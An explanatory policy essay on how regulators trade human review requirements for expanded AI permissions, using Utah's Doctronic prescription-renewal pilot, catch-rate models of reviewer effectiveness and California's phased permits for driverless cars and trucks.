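# Human Presence Requirements as a Bargaining Term in Approvals to Expand AI Use

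## What does it mean to trade a human presence requirement for wider permission?

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions for people who already take a medicine. In return, Doctronic agreed that a licensed physician would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. The company needed the state's consent because, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not otherwise let an AI program handle prescriptions.

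The physician's check is a human presence requirement, which is a condition of a permit, clearance, law or policy that a person supervise, review or approve what an AI system does. Doctronic got scope, which covers the tasks a system may do, where, for whom, how often and with how much independence. If Utah later drops the physician's check, the system will renew the same drugs for the same patients, but its scope will still have grown because it will act with more independence.

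Similar exchanges appear in rules for driverless cars, medical devices, automated decisions about people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law puts people into automated decisions or takes them out, cites scholar Ben Green's count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government alone.

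### The four parts of a condition

A human presence requirement has to specify who the person is, what they must do and when, what the system may do in return, and what ends the condition. The signed Utah contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), covers all four, some in more detail than others.

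The person is a physician with a Utah licence. In practice, the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, so the company pays the people who check its product. This doesn't necessarily make them bad reviewers, but describing them only as doctors leaves out who pays them.

Human reviewers check each renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients they check each renewal afterwards, and after that they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. In return, the system may renew drugs on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. The state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over renewals that follow these terms.

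The contract gives the least detail about the exit criterion, which is the test a system must pass before the regulator stops requiring a person, in this case a physician, to check it. Doctronic's review plan has patient counts and a list of rates to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but no pass mark for any of those rates. With patient counts alone, the system would move to the next phase once it reached the required number, however well or badly it had performed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves on. That is closer to a test, but officials still decide what counts as consistent.

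The permission can also end before the condition has been lifted. Utah's agreement runs for twelve months, with one possible extension, and either side can terminate it early. If that happens while physicians are still checking every renewal, the system loses its permission without having met a criterion for ending those checks.

### Three forms of the trade

Under an entry condition, the system may run only with the required person in place. Colorado lets government agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects on people only if someone with training and the authority to alter those decisions can review them. A permit to test an automated car with a safety driver aboard, who must take over when needed, works the same way.

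An exemption frees a system from stricter rules because a person is involved in its use. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, software that advises a health professional is generally exempt from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Crootof and colleagues describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified for this exemption.

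A phased permission is an approval in which the regulator relaxes the human presence requirement in steps, as in Utah. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state used this approach again in October 2026, when it approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review.

How much the regulator gives up varies considerably between these arrangements. With an entry condition it gives up little, since the developer must supply the person for as long as the system runs. That continuing obligation makes the developer likely to return and ask for relief. An exemption is riskier because the person replaces some other form of scrutiny. If the clinician does not really review the software's advice, there may be no FDA examination to find the fault. In a phased permission, the person is there partly to collect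 evidence. Each review should help the regulator decide whether reviews are still necessary, provided that somebody has said what result would count against the system.

Real arrangements combine these forms. Utah's phased permission relies on an exemption, because the licensing division has agreed not to enforce certain rules during the phases.

### What the person is for

A regulator may ask for a human presence requirement for any of several reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, and these roles require different things of that person.

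| Role | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, unsuited to the case or biased | Power to change the result, and the knowledge to see that it needs changing |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A working override and time to use it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons to the people a decision affects | Insight into how the system reached its output |
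| Dignitary | Spare people from having a machine alone decide about them | Real attention to the individual |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Real control, if the blame is to be fair; otherwise only a name |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Visibility |
| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its adoption | Ordinary human speed |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A place on the payroll |
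| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Familiarity with both |

One person can hold several of these roles and do well at one while failing at another. Someone who sees the system's reasoning but cannot alter its output can explain a decision but not correct it. Someone who can do neither can still take the blame. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated truck with an alert human at the wheel, who might be there to correct errors, to satisfy a labour union or to absorb liability. The regulator needs to know which purpose the human serves before it can judge whether the condition is working.

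Human reviewers may succeed only partly, even at a single role. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations MIDAS made on its own were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part. If the reviewers caused that difference, they prevented many false accusations, though the cases they saw may have differed from the others. They also put an official's judgement behind accusations that were wrong nearly half the time. After a class action, the state committed itself to involving a person in every fraud determination. These figures suggest that this is an improvement but falls far short of solving the problem.

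The catalogue has no row for reassuring the public. This role is closest to the stand-in role and has some overlap with the justificatory one. Reassurance requires the least of the person and works immediately. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the law behind Utah's scheme, described the project as reinforcing the principle of "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That could reassure Utahns before a physician had caught any errors.

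People also justify some human roles by citing others. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals with a stake in keeping their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to correct errors. They may well be right, but their argument rules out the cheaper remedy of requiring a better system.

### Where the person stands

Human oversight is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A person in the loop must act before the system's output takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system run and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give examples of both from clinical trials. A researcher who confirms the AI's choice of participants is in the loop. If the AI processes reports of minor side effects by itself and passes on only those it cannot handle, the researcher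 is on the loop. The paper adds a third role, the "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

The meaning of "human in the loop" is not settled. Crootof and colleagues count many people "on the loop" as "in the loop," and they leave out any requirement that the person be effective because so many laws omit it too.

Review after the fact fits neither term well. In the second phase of the Utah plan, the physician reviews the prescription after the pharmacy has received it. The physician may be able to correct a mistake, but the plan does not depend on them to prevent it.

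A remote supervisor works somewhere else and relies on a data connection, like the staff who advise driverless cars in uncertain situations. Remote supervisors can be in the loop or on the loop. Distance affects what they can see and how fast they can act, and a condition that requires only "human supervision" doesn't specify either.

Supervision can also exist in name only. In the Utah contract, the licensing division agrees not to discipline clinicians whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who do not deal directly with the patient, although patients keep whatever legal remedies they had. The clause presumably exists because a prescription normally carries a prescriber's name. Naming a clinician does not check for dangerous drug interactions, so in the third phase, when physicians review only a sample, most renewals will depend on the AI and its other safeguards.

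The difference between nominal and effective oversight matters to all these positions. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally present but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes, and effective when the person's presence measurably reduces harmful errors. Some rules are meant to exclude nominal oversight. Under European guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, oversight should be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

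That is a sensible minimum, but it describes the reviewer's position, not their results. A competent reviewer with full authority may still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, goes further and says that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If so, better job descriptions will not help much.

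The easiest measure to collect is the agreement rate, which is how often the reviewer accepts the system's output. It can mislead because it doesn't show the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals, of which 20 are wrong. A physician who approves everything has an agreement rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. One who stops 15 of the wrong renewals and approves the rest has an agreement rate of 98.5% and a catch rate of 75%. The Utah contract requires Doctronic to report agreement rates. Measuring the catch rate would also require an independent way to find out which renewals were wrong.

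### How to tell a bargain from an order

Many human presence requirements involve no bargaining. Two United Nations conventions on road traffic, of 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, and neither was negotiated with self-driving car companies. Calling a condition bargained requires evidence that the applicant influenced it. The best evidence comes from an applicant's own proposal that contains the condition, changes between drafts, and letters, comments or testimony in which a company offers supervision or asks for less of it.

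Utah's records contain several of these. Doctronic approached the state with its proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The contract incorporates that proposal, including the physician reviews, as a binding schedule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps, including a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, criticism from outside reviewers, possible revisions and a meeting to "negotiate terms". The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical board that medical professionals had suggested many changes before launch and that the pilot included many of them.

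This is good evidence that the parties bargained over the agreement as a whole, but it doesn't show who first suggested checking 250 patients. Doctronic may have offered that number, or added it after a reviewer asked. The final proposal is public, but the contract commits the state to classify the company's application as a protected record, and without earlier drafts we can't tell which happened.

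The Cures Act exemption works as a standing offer that a developer can accept by designing a product to fit, without negotiating with anyone. Duke's dealings with officials show it seeking the exemption, not shaping its terms. Any bargaining over the terms would have happened while Congress and the FDA were writing the rules, so for exemptions, the place to look is the comments and testimony from that period.

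A condition reached by bargaining can still be a good one. Applicants often know better than regulators where their systems fail, and regulators can ask for a lot in exchange for permission. Utah gets monthly data from Doctronic, and its standard process lets officials test a product for failures before they sign. Conditions set without bargaining can also be flawed. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would have required makers of high-risk systems to keep overseers aware of the human tendency to defer to machines, but Crootof and colleagues point out that it didn't explain how.

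The better reason for suspicion is that a bargain leaves some parties out. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce declined on the ground that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, a check that had also helped Doctronic get permission in the first place.

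## Why do regulators and developers settle on this condition?

Utah's officials could answer the medical board by pointing to a physician, and Doctronic had its own physicians to offer. This partly explains why human presence requirements are so common. They are quick to write, easy to describe and cheap at first, and the parties can sign one without agreeing on how good the AI is.

The last of these advantages is probably the most important. Suppose a developer believes its system makes an error once in a thousand decisions, while the regulator fears the rate is thirty times higher. To set a performance standard, they would have to agree on which errors count, how to find them and how many are too many, and the regulator may have no staff who can do this. They can both accept a human reviewer right away, because the developer expects the reviewer to find few errors and soon become unnecessary,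 while the regulator expects the reviewer to stop the errors it fears.

### What each party gets

Requiring a human presence gives a regulator a safeguard it can point to when it announces an approval. It also gives the regulator time to watch the system before making a permanent decision, usually at the developer's expense. And it provides someone to hold accountable, since a licensing board can discipline a physician but has no established way to discipline a model. Crootof and colleagues think regulators find the human in the loop a tempting target partly because that person is much easier to identify than the engineers, managers and buyers who shaped the system.

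The developer gets into the market, where it can gather data it couldn't get in a laboratory, including a record of the system's mistakes that reviewers correct. It also gets a precedent to show the next regulator. It may face lighter duties, because EU privacy law puts extra obligations on decisions that a machine makes alone. Some of the blame for errors may also fall on the reviewer.

Government agencies that use AI also have a legal reason to add a person. Teachers in Houston won a due process claim over an algorithm their school district used to rate them, because they could not find out how it calculated their scores. Crootof and colleagues think such claims are harder to win when a person is involved in the process. This is presumably true even if that person doesn't understand the scores any better than the teachers did.

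A human presence requirement preserves work for professions and union members, which also lets them keep some influence over how fast the technology spreads. A drivers' union, for example, has an interest in a rule that keeps a driver at the wheel. Support from these groups is useful to regulators and developers because a profession that opposes a permit can delay it.

Members of the public get assurance, and perhaps someone to complain to, but they are the least able to check whether that assurance is justified. A patient or benefit claimant usually knows only that a person was involved, while the developer has the data, the regulator can demand it, and the reviewers know how long they spend on each case.

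### The default answer in 2026

Keeping a human in the loop is "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in American government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). Montana imposes this requirement in a single sentence. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), if an AI system's recommendation or decision could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, a human "in an appropriate responsible position" must review it and may reject or change it. The provision doesn't specify how much time the reviewer should have, what they should see or how many errors they should catch. The legislature has been more specific elsewhere. Its rules on facial recognition, in Montana Code Annotated's *Meaningful human review* (2025), require agencies that run their own facial recognition service to plan training in its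 capabilities and limitations.

In other states, human review is a default but seldom the only legal requirement. New York prohibits automated decisions about public benefits without human oversight and also requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a system, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*. A fifth of state AI bills in 2025 dealt with agencies' own use of AI, and AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* describes an emphasis on transparency, audits, ethics boards and inventories.

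Legislators have begun to apply the idea to their own work. In December 2026, California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains no human review requirement, although Spatola also finds the idea there. It recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states free to govern their own use of AI. If Congress agreed, Montana could keep its rule for agencies, but a state might lose a rule requiring private companies to employ reviewers. The framework also calls for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules. These could lead to more human presence requirements,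 since whoever runs a sandbox has to set conditions and a reviewer is the easiest to ask for.

### What a believed catch rate can buy

A small model shows what is at stake. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors, and a person reviews every decision. If N is the number of decisions, e is the AI's error rate and c is the reviewers' catch rate, the number of errors that get through is

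N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year. If the public believes that reviewers catch 90% of them, but they really catch 30%, then 700 errors get through instead of the expected 100. A nominal condition therefore gets the developer the permission that people would give to a much safer system. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as nobody has measured c, the share of errors that reviewers catch.

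If the regulator allows ten times as many decisions because reviewers are present, the AI makes 10,000 errors, and reviewers who catch 30% of them miss 7,000. Reviewers would have to catch 90% just to match the 1,000 errors the original system would have made without them. The condition can therefore make each decision safer and still increase total harm, if the regulator allows enough additional decisions in return.

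The larger scope also makes it harder to keep c where it was. At six minutes a case, 100,000 reviews take 10,000 hours, or five or six people working full time. A million reviews would need more than fifty. If the developer stops hiring at twenty, each case gets about two minutes. Developers automate largely to save people's time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if there were enough workers to review every decision faithfully, there would be no need for automation. That goes too far, since checking a decision can take much less time than making it.

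So far the model leaves out the mistakes made by the people the AI replaces. The table shows how the yearly number of errors changes when the AI takes over the other 900,000 decisions, depending on who made those decisions before.

| Who made the other 900,000 decisions before | Change the public expects (90% catch rate) | Actual change (30% catch rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 more errors | 6,300 more errors |
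| Professionals who err in 0.5% of cases | 3,600 fewer | 1,800 more |
| Professionals who err in 2% of cases | 17,100 fewer | 11,700 fewer |

With a 30% catch rate, 0.7% of all decisions are wrong after review, but the public believes the figure is 0.1%. This false belief leads to the wrong choice only if the professionals' own error rate is between those two numbers. If their error rate is above 0.7%, the expansion reduces errors despite the weak reviewers, and if it is above 1%, the AI would make fewer errors than they do even without a reviewer.

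An approval may still be sound even if critics show that reviewers catch few errors. A company that shows its AI beats the average professional would still need separate evidence that its reviewers have any effect.

The model also gives all errors equal weight, even though an AI may repeat the same mistake every time, while professionals' mistakes vary. Where nobody made the decisions before, people may have gone without something they needed. A count of incorrect prescription renewals leaves out the patient who runs out of medicine because no doctor was available.

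### Reassurance and appearances

The political scientist Murray Edelman described a similar trade in the 1960s. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) argues that some groups want resources from regulation, meaning goods or freedom to act, while others want symbols which suggest that somebody has a threat under control. A single policy can give companies the resources and everyone else the symbols, and leave both groups content. Edelman developed this argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). When an approval to expand AI use requires a human reviewer, the wider scope of use is the resource, and the reviewer can serve as the symbol.

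Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, uses the example of gas and electricity prices. If private companies could raise prices at will, with no pretence of government supervision, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a state commission permits the same increases, few people object, even though economists had concluded that such regulation typically did little to keep prices low. Edelman thought people are most eager for this kind of reassurance when they are anxious and the facts are ambiguous. He held that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them, and that officials didn't have to be cynical to offer this reassurance.

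AI fits those circumstances well because many people worry about it and hardly anyone outside the developer can tell how often a given system is wrong. Edelman also thought that people rely less on symbols when they can see what is happening to them. If he was right, nominal oversight should last longer where errors are hard to spot, as in a benefits assessment, than where they are obvious, as in a car crash.

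Edelman's theory explains why people accept a safeguard, not whether it works. Public trust looks the same whether the reviewers are good or bad. Edelman accepted that not all policy is symbolic, so anyone who uses his theory against a particular condition still has to find out what share of errors the reviewers catch.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, apply a related idea to automated decisions. They distinguish between a human being in the loop, which requires meaningful influence over particular cases, and a human only *appearing* to be. They call the mere appearance "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that survive only as decoration, like the shutter click on a phone camera. Their example is a motor vehicle office clerk who tells you that your paperwork is wrong. Because you see a person, you assume you can argue your case, but the clerk has no power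 to make an exception.

The paper points out that companies and state agencies have an incentive to keep up this appearance, because some users dislike dealing with a machine alone. It warns that the public may be "lulled" into accepting automation it should have refused. The opposite also happens. Delivery robots on the Berkeley campus looked autonomous in 2019, but workers in Colombia were sending them directions every five to ten seconds. People then overrate the machine, which makes it harder for regulators to judge whether it is ready to run alone.

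Their grid has only two values for each question, though they acknowledge that real cases come in degrees. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors really is in the loop, but in the model people believe the reviewer catches 90%. Two possible remedies are to raise the catch rate or to publish it. Publishing it is easier, but a developer with a low rate has little reason to volunteer it. Neither Edelman nor *Strange Loops* measures what people believe about AI reviewers, so the 90% is only an assumption. If the public already expects little from reviewers, the condition reassures people less than its critics suppose.

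### Adding a person without designing the system

Crootof and colleagues make a more basic objection, that policymakers are mistaken to expect a person and a machine working together to have the strengths of both. They trace the mistake to a habit that engineers call MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does well, for use in air traffic control. The expectation seems natural because machines are good at routine work and humans at improvising.

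Pairing a human with a machine can also combine the weaknesses of both. The human slows the machine down but still can't think fast enough to keep up with it. The human is often left to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Crootof and colleagues also note that it is odd to ask people to monitor a system built to outperform them.

One of their cases is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship already had humans in the loop, and a rule requiring another would not have made the display easier to read.

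The catch-rate model also needs to account for reviewers overturning correct decisions. Of the original 100,000 decisions, 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers who catch 30% of those errors fix 300. If they also reverse 0.5% of the 99,000 correct decisions, they add 495 errors, and the system would make fewer errors without them.

Some losses are harder to count, such as the loss of qualitative information. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often leave out such information, which changes the nature of the decision and is one reason human and machine decision-making are not readily compatible. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary may be unable to restore what was left out. The catch rate may also fall over time. Spatola reports that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A regulator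 that measures c in the first month of a pilot could easily overestimate it.

The argument rules out treating the reviewer's presence as evidence that the combination of human and machine works. I would not read it as a case against human reviewers in general, and Crootof and colleagues don't offer it as one. They mention teams of humans and computers that, at least for a while, played better chess than either did alone. The disasters they describe are also a selection of failures, so they show how combined systems fail but not how often.

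### The case for starting with a person

A regulator deciding on an application has to compare a human presence requirement with the available alternatives, which may be worse, because it can't wait for a perfect human-machine system.

When the law reserves a task for licensed people, as with prescriptions, refusing to allow AI even with a human present amounts to a ban. If the law doesn't address the task, refusing to set a condition may mean having no rule, and companies then tend to remove people to save money and time. Crootof and colleagues cite YouTube, which removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, some 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors is poor protection but better than none, provided they don't overturn too many correct decisions.

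A supervised start also has option value, the benefit of deciding later with better information. Suppose professionals err in 1% of cases, and the AI's error rate after review is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3%. If the regulator immediately allows the AI to be used for a million decisions a year, it should expect 16,500 errors a year, compared with 10,000 from the professionals. A cautious regulator would refuse, but it would then never learn whether it had turned down a system with the 0.3% error rate, which would have prevented 7,000 errors a year.

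A one-year pilot of 100,000 decisions is expected to cause 650 extra errors. The regulator can then expand the system if it turns out to be good, avoiding those 7,000 errors a year, or stop if it turns out to be bad. This is a very good trade, and laboratory testing may never be able to replace the pilot, since some faults appear only when real people use a product. *Strange Loops* similarly allows temporary human help behind an unfinished system, because developers can study how people use it before the automation is ready.

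Much of the protection in this example comes from the pilot's size, which a regulator could cap without requiring a reviewer. The reviewer's distinct contribution is information about the AI's errors, which is unreliable if the reviewer misses many of them. For the earlier AI that errs in 1% of cases, reviewers who catch 30% of errors will find 300 in 100,000 decisions and report an error rate of 0.3%. If professionals err in 0.5% of cases, the regulator will conclude that the AI is better than they are and may let it run alone, even though it errs twice as often.

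So the option is worth having only if somebody measures the results properly, and many governments are not set up to do so. Nearly every US state has launched some kind of AI pilot, but according to Government Technology's coverage of Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), only seven had established ways to evaluate what their AI deployments achieve. Those figures cover states' own use of AI, not the permits they give to companies, but a state that can't evaluate its own pilots will probably struggle to evaluate a developer's. If a regulator learns nothing from the pilot and expands anyway, the expected result in the example above is 6,500 extra errors a year.

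The regulator must also be able to withdraw an approval. This gets harder as customers come to depend on the product and the professionals who used to do the work move on to other jobs. Utah's twelve-month limit helps because Doctronic's permission lapses unless someone decides to extend it, whereas an open-ended approval continues until someone revokes it.

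## How have safety drivers been exchanged for driverless permits?

A California permit to deploy driverless cars lasts until the state suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the requirements for getting one matter a lot. A company must first test its cars with a person at the wheel. California adopted a revised version of this phased process on 28 April 2026. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic is also phased, but California's process has more exact numbers, and people have argued over it for much longer.

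### From a test driver to an empty seat

In the first phase, a safety driver sits in the driver's seat. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires this person to watch the road and the system and be able to take over immediately. The driver works for the company, as Doctronic's physicians do, but the state restricts who can do the job. Drivers need three years with a valid licence, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time. A conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years disqualifies them. The company has to teach them what its system can't do and how to recover from hazardous situations.

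In the second phase, the company tests with nobody in the driver's seat. It can carry members of the public but can't charge them. It has to monitor each vehicle continuously and answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The third phase is deployment, when the company can sell its vehicles or charge for rides and deliveries. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington, a law firm.

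| Phase | Driver's seat | Miles to complete, light vehicles | Miles to complete, heavy vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Occupied | 50,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | Empty | None, unless the company widens its permit | None, unless the company widens its permit |

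A robotaxi company needs 100,000 test miles before it can charge for driverless rides. A truck company needs a million, with at least 200,000 in California. Unlike companies testing light vehicles, it can drive the rest in other states if it sends California the same reports about those miles.

Like Utah's patient counts, the mileage requirements specify an amount of driving rather than a safety result. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in ten days. The DMV also requires companies to submit data on collisions, system failures and hard braking. Before deployment, they must submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk). The DMV can bring in outside experts to review it.

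Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". California's officials therefore still decide what is safe enough, just as Utah's officials decide what counts as "consistent safety", though California's have much more information on which to base their decision.

Some of that evidence comes from the safety drivers. Each month the company has to report every time a driver took over because of a system failure. The reports include only failures that drivers caught, so they can't show how many drivers missed. The definition of a failure also covers only malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably, and a company could argue that a bad decision by working software isn't a malfunction. If the DMV accepted that argument, some of the most useful interventions would go unreported.

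### When the driver has to come back

A company that has emptied the driver's seat may have to fill it again. Seven kinds of change require a modified permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

During driverless testing, each application to expand the testing conditions requires 25,000 miles with a safety driver. For trucks, the requirement is 250,000 miles, at least 50,000 of them in California. A company that tests empty cars by day and wants to test them at night must first put drivers back in some of its cars. It must therefore keep its permit for testing with drivers valid throughout driverless testing.

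The terms are easier after deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the same number of extra miles and an updated safety case, but lets the company drive those miles with or without a safety driver. This is reasonable if the system has already done well without one. It also means the company may never bring safety drivers back, even when it moves to a kind of road its cars have never used commercially.

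The seven changes don't include a larger fleet. A company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 of the same model, on the same roads, without triggering the mileage requirement for a wider deployment permit. The DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet, but only after it has found a problem.

The DMV can also order a company to put a safety driver or support worker back in its vehicles. This is milder than suspending the permit, which the DMV might hesitate to do when thousands of people use the service. The company can ask the DMV to lift the order by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. But a company that dismissed its safety drivers years ago can't replace them immediately, so the order might amount to a suspension until it hires more.

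### The bargaining over cars and trucks

The California DMV's first draft of its deployment rules, in December 2015, would have required a licensed driver in every self-driving car. Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, objected publicly. The revised draft of September 2016 allowed for cars without a driver. According to the DMV, the state approved its driverless rules in February 2018 after several more rounds of comment. The change between drafts suggests bargaining, but it doesn't prove that Google's objection was decisive.

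The state still excluded most heavy vehicles, even with a driver on board. When the DMV and the highway patrol began to discuss a framework for driverless trucks, legislators introduced AB 316, which would have required human safety drivers in them for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates supported it. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it.

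California's AB 316, which would have required a human in autonomous trucks, passed the Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, calling it "unnecessary" because the DMV already had the authority to regulate these trucks (Office of the Governor, *AB 316 Veto Message*, 2023). Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override him, but the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, according to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*.

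Legislators tried again with AB 2286, which Newsom vetoed on 27 September 2024. The DMV had published draft rules for trucks four weeks earlier, which gave him an alternative to offer. Newsom (2024) wrote in *AB 2286 Veto Message* that the rules would provide "a gradual transition to driverless operations" through phased permits. He complained that California was the only state that actively prohibited these vehicles, while 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing. He also wrote that his office had proposed several rounds of amendments but the other side had not accepted them. He didn't describe the amendments, so it isn't clear how close the two sides came to a deal.

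Both sides offered a human presence requirement but disagreed about who could end it. The bills would keep the person on board until the legislature's terms allowed a change, while the draft rules would let a company remove the person by completing its miles and satisfying the DMV. This difference matters most to a truck company because much of the saving from automation comes from not paying a driver.

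A third bill, AB 33, would have banned autonomous vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a human operator. It never reached Newsom because the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 9 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*.

The state loosened its truck rules before adopting them. The 2024 draft would have limited trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or higher. The final version bars them only from local roads with limits of 25 or lower, with an exception for direct routes between places such as depots and fuel stations. Truck companies had an interest in this change, since a truck that can't reach a warehouse needs a human driver for the last few miles. The DMV took comments on three revised versions in 2025 and 2026, and those comments would show who asked for the change.

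Cannon (2026) reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that driverless trucks still can't carry placarded hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversize loads or household removals. The industry seemed satisfied with the rules, which an executive at PlusAI, a developer of self-driving trucks, called "a clear path to commercialization". Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that by 18 August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permits to test heavy trucks.

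### Is the driver there for safety or for the job?

The case for keeping a person in the truck rests on safety and jobs. AB 33's findings list the two concerns separately. According to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, they first cite the technology's reliance on complex algorithms prone to unforeseen errors, then the threat its spread poses to the livelihoods of thousands of drivers and delivery workers. Supporters often make both arguments at once. After the 2023 veto, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher of the California Labor Federation called driverless trucks dangerous and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs, according to Fortune (2023).

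If a driver is required for safety, the requirement should end once trucks crash less without drivers than with them. But the job-protection argument for requiring a driver gets stronger as trucks improve, because trucks that drive well alone will replace people. A good safety record therefore can't satisfy someone whose objection is about work. AB 2286 would have made the state report on both public safety and employment, but a report couldn't settle how much weight to give each.

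The industry makes a similar pair of arguments, that driverless trucks can save lives and that they can relieve a shortage of drivers, as Jenkins (2026) describes in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. Neither the shortage nor the risk to jobs is evidence of whether the trucks are safe.

On 5 August 2026, the Teamsters sued the DMV over its rules for self-driving trucks. The headline of the press release from Teamsters California (2026) describes the suit as a way to protect the public from "driverless truck dangers", but the legal claim has much more to do with jobs than with crashes. The union argues that the DMV skipped a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, an economic study that California requires for major regulations. It also calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. According to *Teamsters sue California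 over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), the union wants the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules and to declare that the state adopted them in error.

The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that favours limited government, concedes that the union may be right about the missing study. But it objects that the suit seeks a return to the ban on driverless trucks instead of the study, and that the union is using safety to hide its concerns about labour.

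The second objection describes the lawsuit fairly, but it doesn't show that the trucks are safe. The first objection is weaker, because asking a court to throw out a rule is a normal response when an agency has skipped a required step. If the union won, the DMV could presumably do the study and adopt the rules again.

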